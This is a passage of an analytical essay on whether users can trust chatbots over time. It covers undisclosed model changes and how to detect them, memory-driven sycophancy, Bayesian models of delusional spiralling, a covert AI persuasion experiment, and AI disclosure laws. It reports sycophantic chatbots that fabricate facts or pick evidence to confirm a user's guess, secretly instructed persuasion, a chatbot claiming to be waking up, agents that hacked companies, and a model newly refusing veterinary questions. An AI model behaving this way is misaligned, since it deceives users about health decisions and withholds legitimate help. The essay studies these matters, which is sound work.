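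Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method for detecting changes in endpoints that return only text. They look for prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model alters which one is more likely. Eight of the 53 endpoints they monitored showed persistent changes within 23 days, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. Together AI's public list of changes explained one of these cases. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

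Neither method shows whether the answers got better or worse. New hardware alone can shift the probabilities slightly, so many of these changes may not have affected users. The figures also come from services for programmers. A consumer app adds its own instructions, memory and often a router, so it probably changes more frequently.

Some resellers don't seem to deliver the model they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. If the woman's health app bought its answers from such a reseller, she could learn almost nothing about the app from Gemini's published scores. Zhang and colleagues add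 that an endpoint that passes their checks may still change later.

A dishonest provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm, tests for this by measuring how unlikely the advertised model would be to write each answer. When a provider swapped the model for one request in ten, the test, using 200 requests, detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It rarely flagged an honest provider. In one set-up, however, it never detected when the provider substituted the model's previous release. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders can't run the test on closed chatbots such as ChatGPT.

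### An illustration: forty checks, thirteen weeks later

To see how much a possible change should reduce the woman's confidence, suppose she asks her chatbot 40 questions about medicines, looks up the answers, and finds that 38 were right. These figures and those that follow are invented. If she initially treated every level of accuracy as equally likely, she should now expect the chatbot to be right 39/42 of the time, or 93%. She can be 79% confident that its true accuracy is above 90%.

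She then stops checking. Each week there is a 5% chance of an unannounced change that affects these answers. She doesn't know what a change would do, so she assumes that accuracy after one would follow a Beta(8,2) distribution, which has an average of 80%. This is what she would believe if she had checked only eight answers and found seven right.

After 13 weeks, the chance that nothing has changed is 0.95^13, or 51%, so the accuracy she can expect is 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 80%, or about 87%. Her confidence that the true figure is above 90% has dropped to 52%. The table compares this with other situations, including one where changes are only as frequent as in the hourly monitoring.

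| Situation | Expected accuracy | Confidence that accuracy exceeds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the 40 checks | 93% | 79% |
| 13 weeks later, 5% chance of change a week | 87% | 52% |
| 13 weeks later, 0.86 changes a year, as Chauvin and colleagues found | 90% | 68% |
| After a change she knows about | 80% | 23% |

A 5% weekly chance means about 2.6 changes a year, close to the higher of the two measured rates. But those rates count every detectable change, while the illustration concerns only changes that affect accuracy on questions about medicines, which are presumably rarer. So 5% is probably too high for an endpoint, though it may not be for a consumer app, given that OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year.

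The old checks are still useful, though less so than before. Suppose that after the 13 weeks she asks ten new questions and the chatbot gets them all right. From the old and new checks together, she should again expect 93% accuracy, and her confidence that the accuracy exceeds 90% rises to 81%. With only the ten new checks, that confidence would be 69%.

Noticing a decline takes more work. If accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%, the chatbot would be making three times as many mistakes, yet it would still answer ten questions in a row correctly about one time in five. She would need roughly 45 new questions to have an 80% chance of noticing the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That is more than she asked originally, and she would have to repeat the test every time she suspected a change.

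### What past updates show about the next one

The illustration counts against the claim that all evidence about a chatbot becomes worthless when its weights change. Schneider makes a weaker claim, that conclusions don't extend to later versions "without further study", and that study could include the history of earlier updates. The woman chose the Beta(8,2) distribution because she knew nothing about what updates do. Suppose the company had tested each of its last ten updates on the same kind of question, and accuracy had never fallen by more than two percentage points. She would then have good reason to think the eleventh would leave accuracy close to 93%, and knowing about a change would lower her confidence much less.

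The past year's gains on factual benchmarks are some evidence that people who move to a newer major release should expect better answers on average.

A model can improve overall but get worse at particular tasks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial of several versions of Claude on programming tasks. Some newer versions returned empty results or used the wrong format on tasks an older version had completed, and an overall accuracy score would not have revealed this.

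Past updates are also a poor guide when the company does something new. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 used a training signal that OpenAI had just added, and users' experience of earlier, harmless updates would not have prepared them for the result. Outsiders seldom know whether an update was routine, so they can't easily judge how well past updates predict its effects.

### Doctors and newspapers change too

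People don't discard everything they know about a doctor's reliability when she takes a course, or about a newspaper's when it hires an editor. A doctor who was good in March is very probably still good in June, because she keeps most of her knowledge and habits. If she has forgotten something, she may realize it and look it up. But an update to a chatbot can change many of its answers overnight, and those answers won't necessarily include a warning that it has become worse at something.

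A better comparison might be a clinic that keeps the same name but sometimes replaces its doctor without telling the patients. A patient who had seen good doctors there for years would have some reason to trust the new one, since the same people had hired them all. She would have more reason if she knew the clinic examined every candidate. But she would be unwise to assume the new doctor knew about her allergies just because the last one did.

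A newspaper may replace nearly all its reporters over twenty years, yet readers can reasonably go on trusting it if it keeps its rules about sources and corrections. They are trusting the institution more than any reporter, and a chatbot user could likewise rely on the way a company tests its models. But newspaper readers usually hear about a new editor or owner, and they can compare today's paper with last year's. A chatbot user can't put a question to last year's model unless the company still offers it.

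### What fixed versions and change notices would restore

A company can let customers choose a fixed version that it promises not to change. In the illustration, the woman's figures would then stay at 93% and 79% for as long as she used that version. Programmers can often choose a fixed version, but ordinary users of an app usually can't. Fixed versions also expire, and in 2023 OpenAI kept them for only a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* A fixed version keeps its mistakes too, so a user who never updates would miss later improvements and depend on web search for anything new.

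A model's behavior may also change even when its version is fixed. Anthropic states that it doesn't update the weights or configuration of an existing version. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that answers from one such version of Claude drifted between June and August, and that over the same period it began refusing two veterinary questions.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o that found a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight runs in June. The paper concludes that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation. That conclusion seems hasty, because Anthropic's faults show that a model can behave differently while its weights stay the same. The hourly monitoring had also found no change in this version between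 June and December 2025, though that doesn't rule out one in 2026.

Randomness can also look like a change in the model. In *Test Before You Deploy*, a piece of code from one version of Claude passed every test one day and failed one the next. When Chen and colleagues asked the same version of a model the same questions twice, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one comparison and 7.0% in another. One new mistake is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed.

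A company would have to hold more than the weights constant to keep a version fixed in the sense that matters to users. *API-TAIL* notes that honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as the amount of randomness and the default instructions, usually without documenting them. The company would have to keep these settings and the rules for searching the web the same, and the web pages would still change. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer can control most of these things, but few patients will do that.

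Notices of change would help users who can't choose a version. Without them, the woman in the illustration has to average over the possibilities that the chatbot has changed and that it hasn't, which leaves her 87% confident. If the company reliably announced every change, she could stay at 93% after 13 weeks without a notice, and after a notice she would drop to 80% until someone had rechecked the chatbot. Her confidence would be no higher on average, but she would know when to rely on her old checks and when to ask a pharmacist.

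People can infer from a company's silence that its chatbot hasn't changed only if the company announces every change. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations. That covers deliberate changes, but Anthropic couldn't have announced its August faults when they began because it didn't know about them. It has since said that it will test its working systems continuously, which should help it find such faults sooner.

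A notice would be most useful if it gave test results from before and after the change, broken down by subject. The woman can't tell from "improved personality and helpfulness" whether to doubt what the chatbot said about her medicines. If the company reported that accuracy on 3,000 questions about drug interactions had risen from 95% to 96%, she could keep nearly all the confidence that her own 40 checks had given her. She would have to trust the company's figures, unless a hospital or a pharmacists' association ran its own questions after each notice and published the results.

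## What repeated conversations do to one user's beliefs

Even if the company never changed its model, the woman with the two medicines would not get the same chatbot in June as in March. By June the chatbot's stored notes might cover her health, her worries and the tone she prefers, so its answers would depend partly on what she had told it, including what she already believed.

### What a chatbot learns about its user

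With each new message, the model also receives the earlier messages in the conversation. Stored memories last longer. In *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, Werdmuller (2026) quotes a news report about a study of ChatGPT's stored memories. The chatbot had created 96% of them without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

A model can also infer things that nobody told it. In February 2025 Schneider asked ChatGPT to describe her, and it gave accurate results for several standard personality tests without testing her. She also found that it kept a profile of her that included her political views.

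Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether knowing about a user makes models more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a student's history, and checked whether the advice found any fault with the person asking. A memory profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini 16%, but made no significant difference to GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after a long artificial conversation unrelated to the user.

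### Why ten yeses are not ten pieces of evidence

Suppose the woman asks about her medicines ten times over the spring, always sounding hopeful, and gets ten yeses. If each answer came from a separate source that was right 80% of the time, each yes would multiply the odds that the combination is safe by four (0.8/0.2). Starting from even odds, ten yeses would raise the odds to more than a million to one.

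Now suppose that 60% of the time the chatbot says what she hopes to hear, and otherwise gives an answer that is right 80% of the time. She will hear yes 92% of the time if the combination is safe and 68% of the time if it is dangerous. Each yes multiplies the odds by only 1.35, and ten yeses bring her to about 20 to 1. If the chatbot always agreed with her, ten yeses would not change the odds at all.

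Even 20 to 1 is too high, because it would be right only if the chatbot's mistakes were unrelated, and the same model will tend to repeat a mistake. After the first yes, the system might also store a note that she takes both medicines, and later answers might partly depend on that note.

A no would be much more informative than a yes, because this chatbot never says no just to please her. It would divide the odds by four, enough to outweigh four yeses. Someone who only counted answers would dismiss it as an outlier.

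### Evidence made from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this mistake can mislead even a perfect reasoner. They imagine a Bayesian user, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Her initial evidence leaves her with some confidence in each of several hypotheses. She tells the chatbot one of them, and her chance of choosing each hypothesis equals her confidence in it. An unbiased chatbot would ignore her guess and give her examples from the real world, and with enough of them she would find the truth. A sycophantic chatbot gives her the kind of examples she would see if her guess were true, and she mistakes them for independent evidence.

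Averaged over the guesses she might make and the examples she might receive, her confidence in any hypothesis *h* after a new example *d*1 is the same as before:

E[*p*(*h* | *d*0, *d*1)] = *p*(*h* | *d*0)

The chatbot produces each kind of example exactly as often as the user expects to see it, so the examples can't correct her. Suppose 100 such users each start out 70% confident that a combination of medicines is safe. After long conversations, about 70 will be nearly certain that it is safe and about 30 nearly certain that it is dangerous. Their average confidence that it is safe will still be about 70%. These numbers would be the same whether the combination was safe or dangerous.

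Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they told GPT-5.1 their current guess and their confidence in it, and it showed them further sequences. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points out of 100. When GPT-5.1 behaved as it normally does, only 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points. Results were similar when the researchers told the model to choose sequences that fitted the participant's guess.

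Participants who used a version told to praise them did no worse than those who used the ordinary one, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have caused the harm, and a user who watches only for flattery could miss it. But this was a number puzzle with nothing at stake, and people may be more careful about their health.

### A model of the spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) try to explain how people can come to firmly believe outlandish ideas through long conversations with chatbots. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. One is Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

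Their model concerns a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model the true answer is yes, and the user starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time and otherwise says they are dangerous.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, which could be two news stories. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
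3. The chatbot reports a fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make the fact up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which makes her new confidence in an answer proportional to her old confidence multiplied by the probability of hearing that report if the answer were true.

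A naive user assumes that π is zero, so each report that vaccines are safe multiplies her odds that they are safe by 3/2, and each report that they are unsafe multiplies those odds by 2/3. She will be 99% sure of the false answer, that vaccines are unsafe, once she has heard twelve more reports against safety than for it. If the chatbot is impartial, the chance that this ever happens is under 1%.

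Sycophancy makes a user much more likely to become convinced of something false, because her opinion affects what the chatbot reports next. Suppose the chatbot is sycophantic in 60% of rounds (π = 60%) and she has nearly convinced herself that vaccines are dangerous. She will hear evidence of safety in only 24% of rounds, although 60% of the facts support it. The chatbot isn't designed to promote either belief, and if chance had first pushed her toward the true one, it would have strengthened that instead.

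Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, the chatbot's rate of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Even at a π of 10%, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, it happened in half of the conversations. A chatbot that made up facts at the same rate, but at random and without regard to the user's opinion, led to this false certainty less often at every rate.

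They then stopped the chatbot from making anything up, so it could only choose which of the two true facts to report. This helped, but false certainty still became more common as π rose. With π at 60%, the nearly convinced user would hear evidence of safety in about 46% of rounds. That is better than 24%, but the evidence would still slightly favour the false answer. Checking the chatbot's citations would not protect her, because every fact it reported would be true.

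The model probably exaggerates how sycophantic chatbots are. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50% to 70%, based on a 2025 study of several leading language models. But according to Batista and Griffiths, the language models in that study switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. The simulated user also has no other source of information, whereas the woman has a leaflet and a pharmacist.

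### When the user knows about the bias

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and after each report she revises her beliefs about both the vaccines and the chatbot. If the chatbot keeps agreeing with whatever she says, she learns to discount its reports.

She reached false certainty far less often than the naive user, but when π was between 10% and 50%, she still reached it more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy was so obvious that she soon stopped relying on the chatbot. She found it harder to detect sycophancy in a chatbot restricted to true facts, and it misled her more often than one that made facts up.

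Even so, the result is less alarming for her than the paper's title suggests. If a Bayesian starts undecided and makes correct assumptions about her source, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer is at most about 1%, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. The very high rates are for the naive user, who reasons perfectly from a false assumption. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots, and that Torres and another man, Allan Brooks, came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

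### Does flattering advice make people more certain?

Several experiments suggest that sycophantic chatbots can make people surer of their views. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Rathje and colleagues, in which brief conversations with such chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also cite work by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic chatbots made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. In both, people preferred or trusted the sycophantic version more. But the researchers had made these chatbots especially sycophantic, and Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes.

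The best evidence against the spiral is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. If sycophancy entrenches people, they should have ended up further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted.

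When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the groups' views converged less, but were still no further apart than without a chatbot. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to agree with them and allow for it, so they still learn from what it says. This explanation fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than other people did.

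These participants behaved more like Chandra and colleagues' informed user than their naive one. But each conversation was short and carried over no memory of earlier ones, so the study doesn't show what happens over months of conversations. Participants also became more confident in their decisions, including those with no correct answer, where nobody could tell whether the extra confidence was deserved.

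Political views also seem hard to strengthen. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes personalised conversations in which a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken people's opinions on subjects such as housing and immigration. The chatbot could make people less confident in their opinions for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident.

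### Eight weeks of covert argument

The owner of a chatbot that knows its user could also make it work against her views. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, whenever the topic came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

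The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert argument and by 21 points after the open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, although the covert argument's effect on the full three-question scale was barely statistically significant.

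One reason for the difference is that people's conversations rarely gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it do so, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. But the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances received more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The effect also didn't clearly grow from week to week.

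The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words on the topic per conversation, compared with 212 when the argument was open. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that chatbots persuade better than champion debaters mainly because they supply more information faster, which a passing remark can't do.

These results are reassuring about secret campaigns on topics that users seldom raise. They are less reassuring for the woman with the medicines, because she raises the topic herself and reads everything the chatbot says about it, as in the open conversation. The covert chatbot also disagreed with its users, whereas a sycophantic one agrees with them, so the experiment doesn't test the spiral. Velez and colleagues used only a restrained instruction, so a company that trained a model to persuade might have a larger effect.

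### The boiling frog

Schneider worries about a slower process, in which chatbot users face several problems that each seem tolerable but together reduce their autonomy. She compares these users to the frog in the popular story, which stays in a gradually heated pot until it dies. In her account, people first use a chatbot for information, although they can't check how it works. Then they confide in it, and it builds a profile of them. Some come to treat it as a friend, which makes them trust it more, and the company profits when they stay longer.

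Schneider pays particular attention to what she calls adaptive language. In early 2025, dozens of people sent her conversations in which ChatGPT had apparently claimed to be waking up and suggested contacting her. Over long chats, it had picked up each user's interests and style and treated the user as a partner in a unique discovery. She points out that similar prompts may have produced the same behaviour in millions of other chats.

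Coeckelbergh distinguishes deliberately manipulating people's beliefs from leaving them, perhaps by accident, in an epistemic bubble where they don't hear other views. Schneider fears both. The covert persuasion experiment is mainly evidence about manipulation, and it counts against her in two ways. The effect didn't clearly grow over eight weeks, and participants were somewhat more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to go on using it after the study, so some of them seem to have noticed the persuasion. But they trusted it about as much as the control group did, and used it just as much during the study, when they were being paid to.

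Her claim about dependence has better support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title, and compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice daily for five days, and personalisation changed how they sought advice and shared information. People who find friends more tiring to talk to may consult them less, and lose the second opinions that could have corrected the chatbot.

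Schneider's argument is about changes over years, but these experiments lasted days or weeks. She claims that users won't notice the change, but researchers can still test for it by comparing them with people who use a chatbot without memory or no chatbot at all. Until someone does this for long enough, the evidence supports her concern about dependence more than her concern about users' beliefs.

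### What a user can do

The woman could open a new chat with memory switched off. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that this would make some models less agreeable, but would make no significant difference with GPT 5.1. She would then need to type in any facts that matter, such as her kidney disease, because the chatbot would no longer have them. A new chat also doesn't remove the sycophancy that comes from a model's training. In an earlier study that Jain and colleagues cite, models without any history approved of 42% of the actions that human judges had found wrong.

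It probably also helps if the user doesn't reveal the answer she wants. Jain and colleagues cite findings that models agree more often when users state their view at the outset or put it in the first person. "Do these two medicines interact?" is therefore better than "I think these are fine together, aren't they?" She could also ask twice in separate chats, once sounding hopeful and once sounding worried, and ignore both answers if they differ. If they match, she has at least ruled out one source of error.

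Asking for the opposing case may help only partly. In the number puzzle, people whose chatbot chose sequences that contradicted their guess lost 21 points of confidence, and 14.1% found the rule, which was more than with the ordinary chatbot but only about half the rate with random sequences. Evidence chosen to contradict a guess is still one-sided, so a user might do better to ask for everything relevant on both sides.

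A chatbot can also argue for almost anything on request. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief. So the woman learns nothing from the fact that a chatbot produced a case against the medicines, since it would have produced one anyway. The case helps only if it contains something she can check, such as a warning in the leaflet.

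Costello and colleagues also found that telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and that later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs. Users can give that instruction themselves, but in the experiment the researchers gave it, to a chatbot they had also told to mislead people. None of these studies tested whether ordinary users who spent several months trying fresh chats, neutral questions or requests for the opposing case ended up with more accurate beliefs. For now, the woman's safest check is one that doesn't depend on what she has told the chatbot, such as the leaflet or a pharmacist who doesn't know which answer she hopes for.

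## What disclosure duties can and cannot repair

In Europe, the law requires the leaflet in the woman's box of medicine, and a regulator approved its wording before the medicine went on sale. A chatbot comes with nothing similar. Some recent laws make AI companies disclose information about their systems, but how much this could help her depends on what they disclose, because each kind of disclosure addresses a different doubt.

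| What the company discloses | What it could give a user reason to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the training data | Expect better answers on subjects with good sources; discount test scores if the model trained on the test questions | Whether the model learned what the sources contained |
| System prompt | Look out for slanted instructions, or stop suspecting them | Slants that come from training |
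| Test results, by subject and version | Believe answers of the tested kind about as often as they proved right | Other subjects, later versions, and mistakes users make themselves |
| Known faults | Doubt some answers and keep relying on others | Faults that nobody has noticed |
| Notices of changes | Rely on earlier checks until a notice arrives | Whether the answers got better or worse, unless test results come with the notice |
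| Sponsorship | Check elsewhere when somebody has paid for a recommendation | The company's own interest in pleasing users |
| Notice that one is talking to a machine | Stop assuming that a person stands behind the answer | How reliable the machine is |

Only the test results would give the woman a direct reason to believe the chatbot's "yes". Training data is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can correct for unrepresentative data during training, so representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. The same is probably true of a model's accuracy about medicines.

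Most of the other disclosures would mainly supply defeaters, meaning reasons for a user to doubt what the chatbot tells her. If the company reported no faults or sponsors, that would reassure her only if she had reason to think it would have reported any that existed. A company that chooses what to disclose and when doesn't give her that reason, which is a good argument for making disclosure a legal duty.

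### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind the popular chatbots. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin, 2026) but left those for general-purpose models unchanged.

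The European Commission's *Article 53*, as amended, requires the developer to keep technical documentation, including how it tested the model and what the results were, and to give it to the authorities if they ask. The developer must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The public gets only a summary of the training content. A pharmacy chain that builds an assistant on someone else's model is therefore entitled to know more about the model than the chain's customers are.

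The rules protect trade secrets at each stage. Authorities must keep what they receive confidential, and developers can withhold business secrets from the companies that build on their models. The template for the public summary requires less detail about licensed data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risks" under the Act. They must still publish the summary.

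Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its first full investigations could open in December, but they would be about AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This fits the expectation in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) that the Office would deal with safety and security first.

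The Act also requires companies, under the European Commission's *Article 50*, to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Some companies had until 2 December, but only to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The AI Office enforces the rule when the same company makes the model and the chatbot, and national authorities enforce it in most other cases.

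The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a notice that they are dealing with an AI lets people adjust their trust in what they read. Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows it is a machine, so she learns nothing from the notice. It is more useful in a chat window on a pharmacy's website, where a pharmacist might be typing. On Sparrow and Flenady's view, a customer there needs to know whether anyone has taken responsibility for the answer, and she at least learns from the notice that perhaps nobody has.

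### What California and the federal government require

California has two relevant laws, both in force since 1 January 2026. The first, AB 2013, requires anyone offering Californians a generative AI system to post a high-level summary of its training data online. The summary covers twelve topics, including the sources of the data and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" or address trade secrets. Companies can therefore protect their secrets by keeping the summary vague.

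California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect that the state's attorney general would have to use the general law on unfair competition, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private citizens could sue only if the missing disclosure had cost them money. A company that lists its sources in detail, however, gives copyright owners material for much larger lawsuits, so disclosing too little may be cheaper.

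OpenAI, Anthropic and Google posted something by the deadline, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, while xAI sued to have the law declared unconstitutional. Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's document as a short summary that touches on each of the twelve topics, and Anthropic's as more structured.

The second law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report with each new model that includes facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. They can redact trade secrets but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. However, the law counts a risk as catastrophic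 only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A chatbot that gives bad advice about medicines to one patient at a time would probably not qualify.

The US has no general federal law on what chatbot companies must disclose, but the government sets disclosure conditions when it buys language models. The July 2025 executive order on "truth-seeking" models led the Office of Management and Budget to issue purchasing guidance that December. Under the guidance, an agency buying a model should obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use rules, a model card or similar document (a short description of how the vendor built and tested the model), user instructions, and a way to report bad answers. It can also ask for more, including system prompts and evaluation results. Under the order, agencies should avoid demanding weights or other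 sensitive technical data where practicable. An agency enforces these terms through its contract, which it can end at the vendor's expense. The public sees the information only if somebody chooses to publish it.

### Does any law require accuracy figures or notice of changes?

None of these rules makes a company tell the public how often its chatbot is right. European authorities can ask for a model's test results, but Article 53 doesn't specify which subjects the developer should test or how well the model should do. The federal rules call for truthful models but don't set an acceptable error rate. The AI Act does require makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to declare how accurate those systems are. But the Omnibus postponed that duty, and a general chatbot isn't normally classed as high-risk.

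AB 2013 comes closest to requiring notice of changes. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* summarises the law as requiring developers to post documentation again for each later release. They must also do so after a substantial modification, which includes any update that materially changes what the system does or how well it performs (Goodwin 2025). In the EU, the Commission expects developers who train a model on more data to update that model's summary at least every six months. Someone who watched these pages closely might discover that a model had changed, but not whether it had become worse at answering questions about medicines.

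The two failures of 2025 show how much could still go undisclosed. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users involved new training, so AB 2013 would probably have required new documentation if it had been in force. But that documentation would have described the training data, and OpenAI had no measurements of sycophancy to disclose. Anthropic's server faults involved no new training, so the company would have had nothing to file.

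### How informative the summaries are

Companies were slow to publish the summaries of training content that the EU requires. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers and a document from Microsoft that looked like one.

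Many more companies published summaries once fines became possible. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, that seemed to need a summary but for which the researchers couldn't find one. Some of these models may be similar enough to others to share a summary.

The researchers grade each summary by asking up to 242 questions about it, such as whether the developer has filled in a field and whether the answer is clear. They give more weight to the important questions and assign separate grades for transparency and usefulness. The best of the 64 summaries they have graded come mostly from small developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while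 Google's received a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness.

The researchers mark optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company has broken the law. A summary can also get a high grade while containing little. Bria AI got an A for usefulness in the first round partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. The usefulness grade measures how well a summary serves people who want to enforce their rights, such as authors whose books a company may have copied. Nobody has graded the summaries for how well they help a reader decide whether to believe an answer.

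They probably wouldn't do well. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no company had named the websites it collected text from, although the template asks for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used. Where Microsoft's document asked whether the company had trained its Phi-4 model on public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The woman with the two medicines could read every summary and still not know whether her chatbot had learned about her medicines from prescribing references or from internet forums.

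The template is part of the reason individual summaries reveal so little. Developers can give the size of their data in one of three bands, and the middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. Maynard, who built a dataset from the summaries, concludes that the template by design limits what readers can learn from any one summary, and that any value comes from comparing them.

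### Does anyone use them?

Maynard and the Dublin researchers have read the summaries, and journalists at Euractiv and Tech Policy Press have written about the researchers' findings. But these readers have mainly been checking whether companies comply. There seems to be no study of whether doctors, librarians or ordinary users have relied on a chatbot more or less because of something in a summary. It would be surprising if many had, since even the researchers struggled to find the documents. OpenAI, for example, put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act.

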